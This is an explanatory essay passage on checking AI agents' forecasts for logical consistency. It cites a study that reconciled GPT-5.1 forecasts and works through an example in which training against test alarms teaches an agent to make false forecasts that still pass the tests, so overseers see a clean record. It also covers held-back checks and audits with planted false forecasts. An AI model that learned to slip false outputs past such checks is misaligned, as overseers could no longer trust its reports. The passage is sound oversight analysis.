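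*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) shows that making forecasts consistent can make them either less or more accurate. When a language model without extra training reconciled related forecasts from GPT-5.1, every measured contradiction disappeared, but the Brier penalty rose by 4 per cent. A small model that the researchers trained for the job removed 82 to 90 per cent of the contradictions and cut the penalty by 9.3 per cent. It read the reasoning behind each forecast, and without that reasoning the penalty fell by only 2.7 per cent. Its training also penalised errors against real outcomes, which isn't possible for an agent's forecasts about effects that nobody can check.

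Suppose an agent makes 100 false forecasts and the tests catch 60. If reviewers investigate every alarm, 40 false forecasts get through. If the developer instead penalises the agent for each alarm, training might turn 40 of the 60 into honest forecasts and the other 20 into false ones that pass the tests. The agent would then be more honest, with 60 false forecasts instead of 100, but all 60 would get through and the overseer would see a clean record. Training reduces the number that get through only if it also makes the agent more honest in the cases the tests miss. That could happen, but the developer would need evidence other than the test results to know that it had.

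This is the argument for using the tests only to monitor the agent. The drawback is that the agent keeps making mistakes the developer knows how to reduce, and people have to deal with them. If the tests also flag a tenth of the 900 true forecasts, reviewers have 150 alarms to investigate. At half an hour each, that takes 75 hours for every 1,000 forecasts, and a company under pressure may start to ignore the alarms.

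Keeping the tests separate from training also takes discipline, because a developer who releases whichever version of an agent sets off the fewest alarms is still selecting for passing the tests. One compromise is to train on some checks and hold others back. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing the checks at random and having an opposing system look for ones the model will fail. To test whether the held-back checks still work, the developer can occasionally add known false forecasts to the record and count how many the checks catch.
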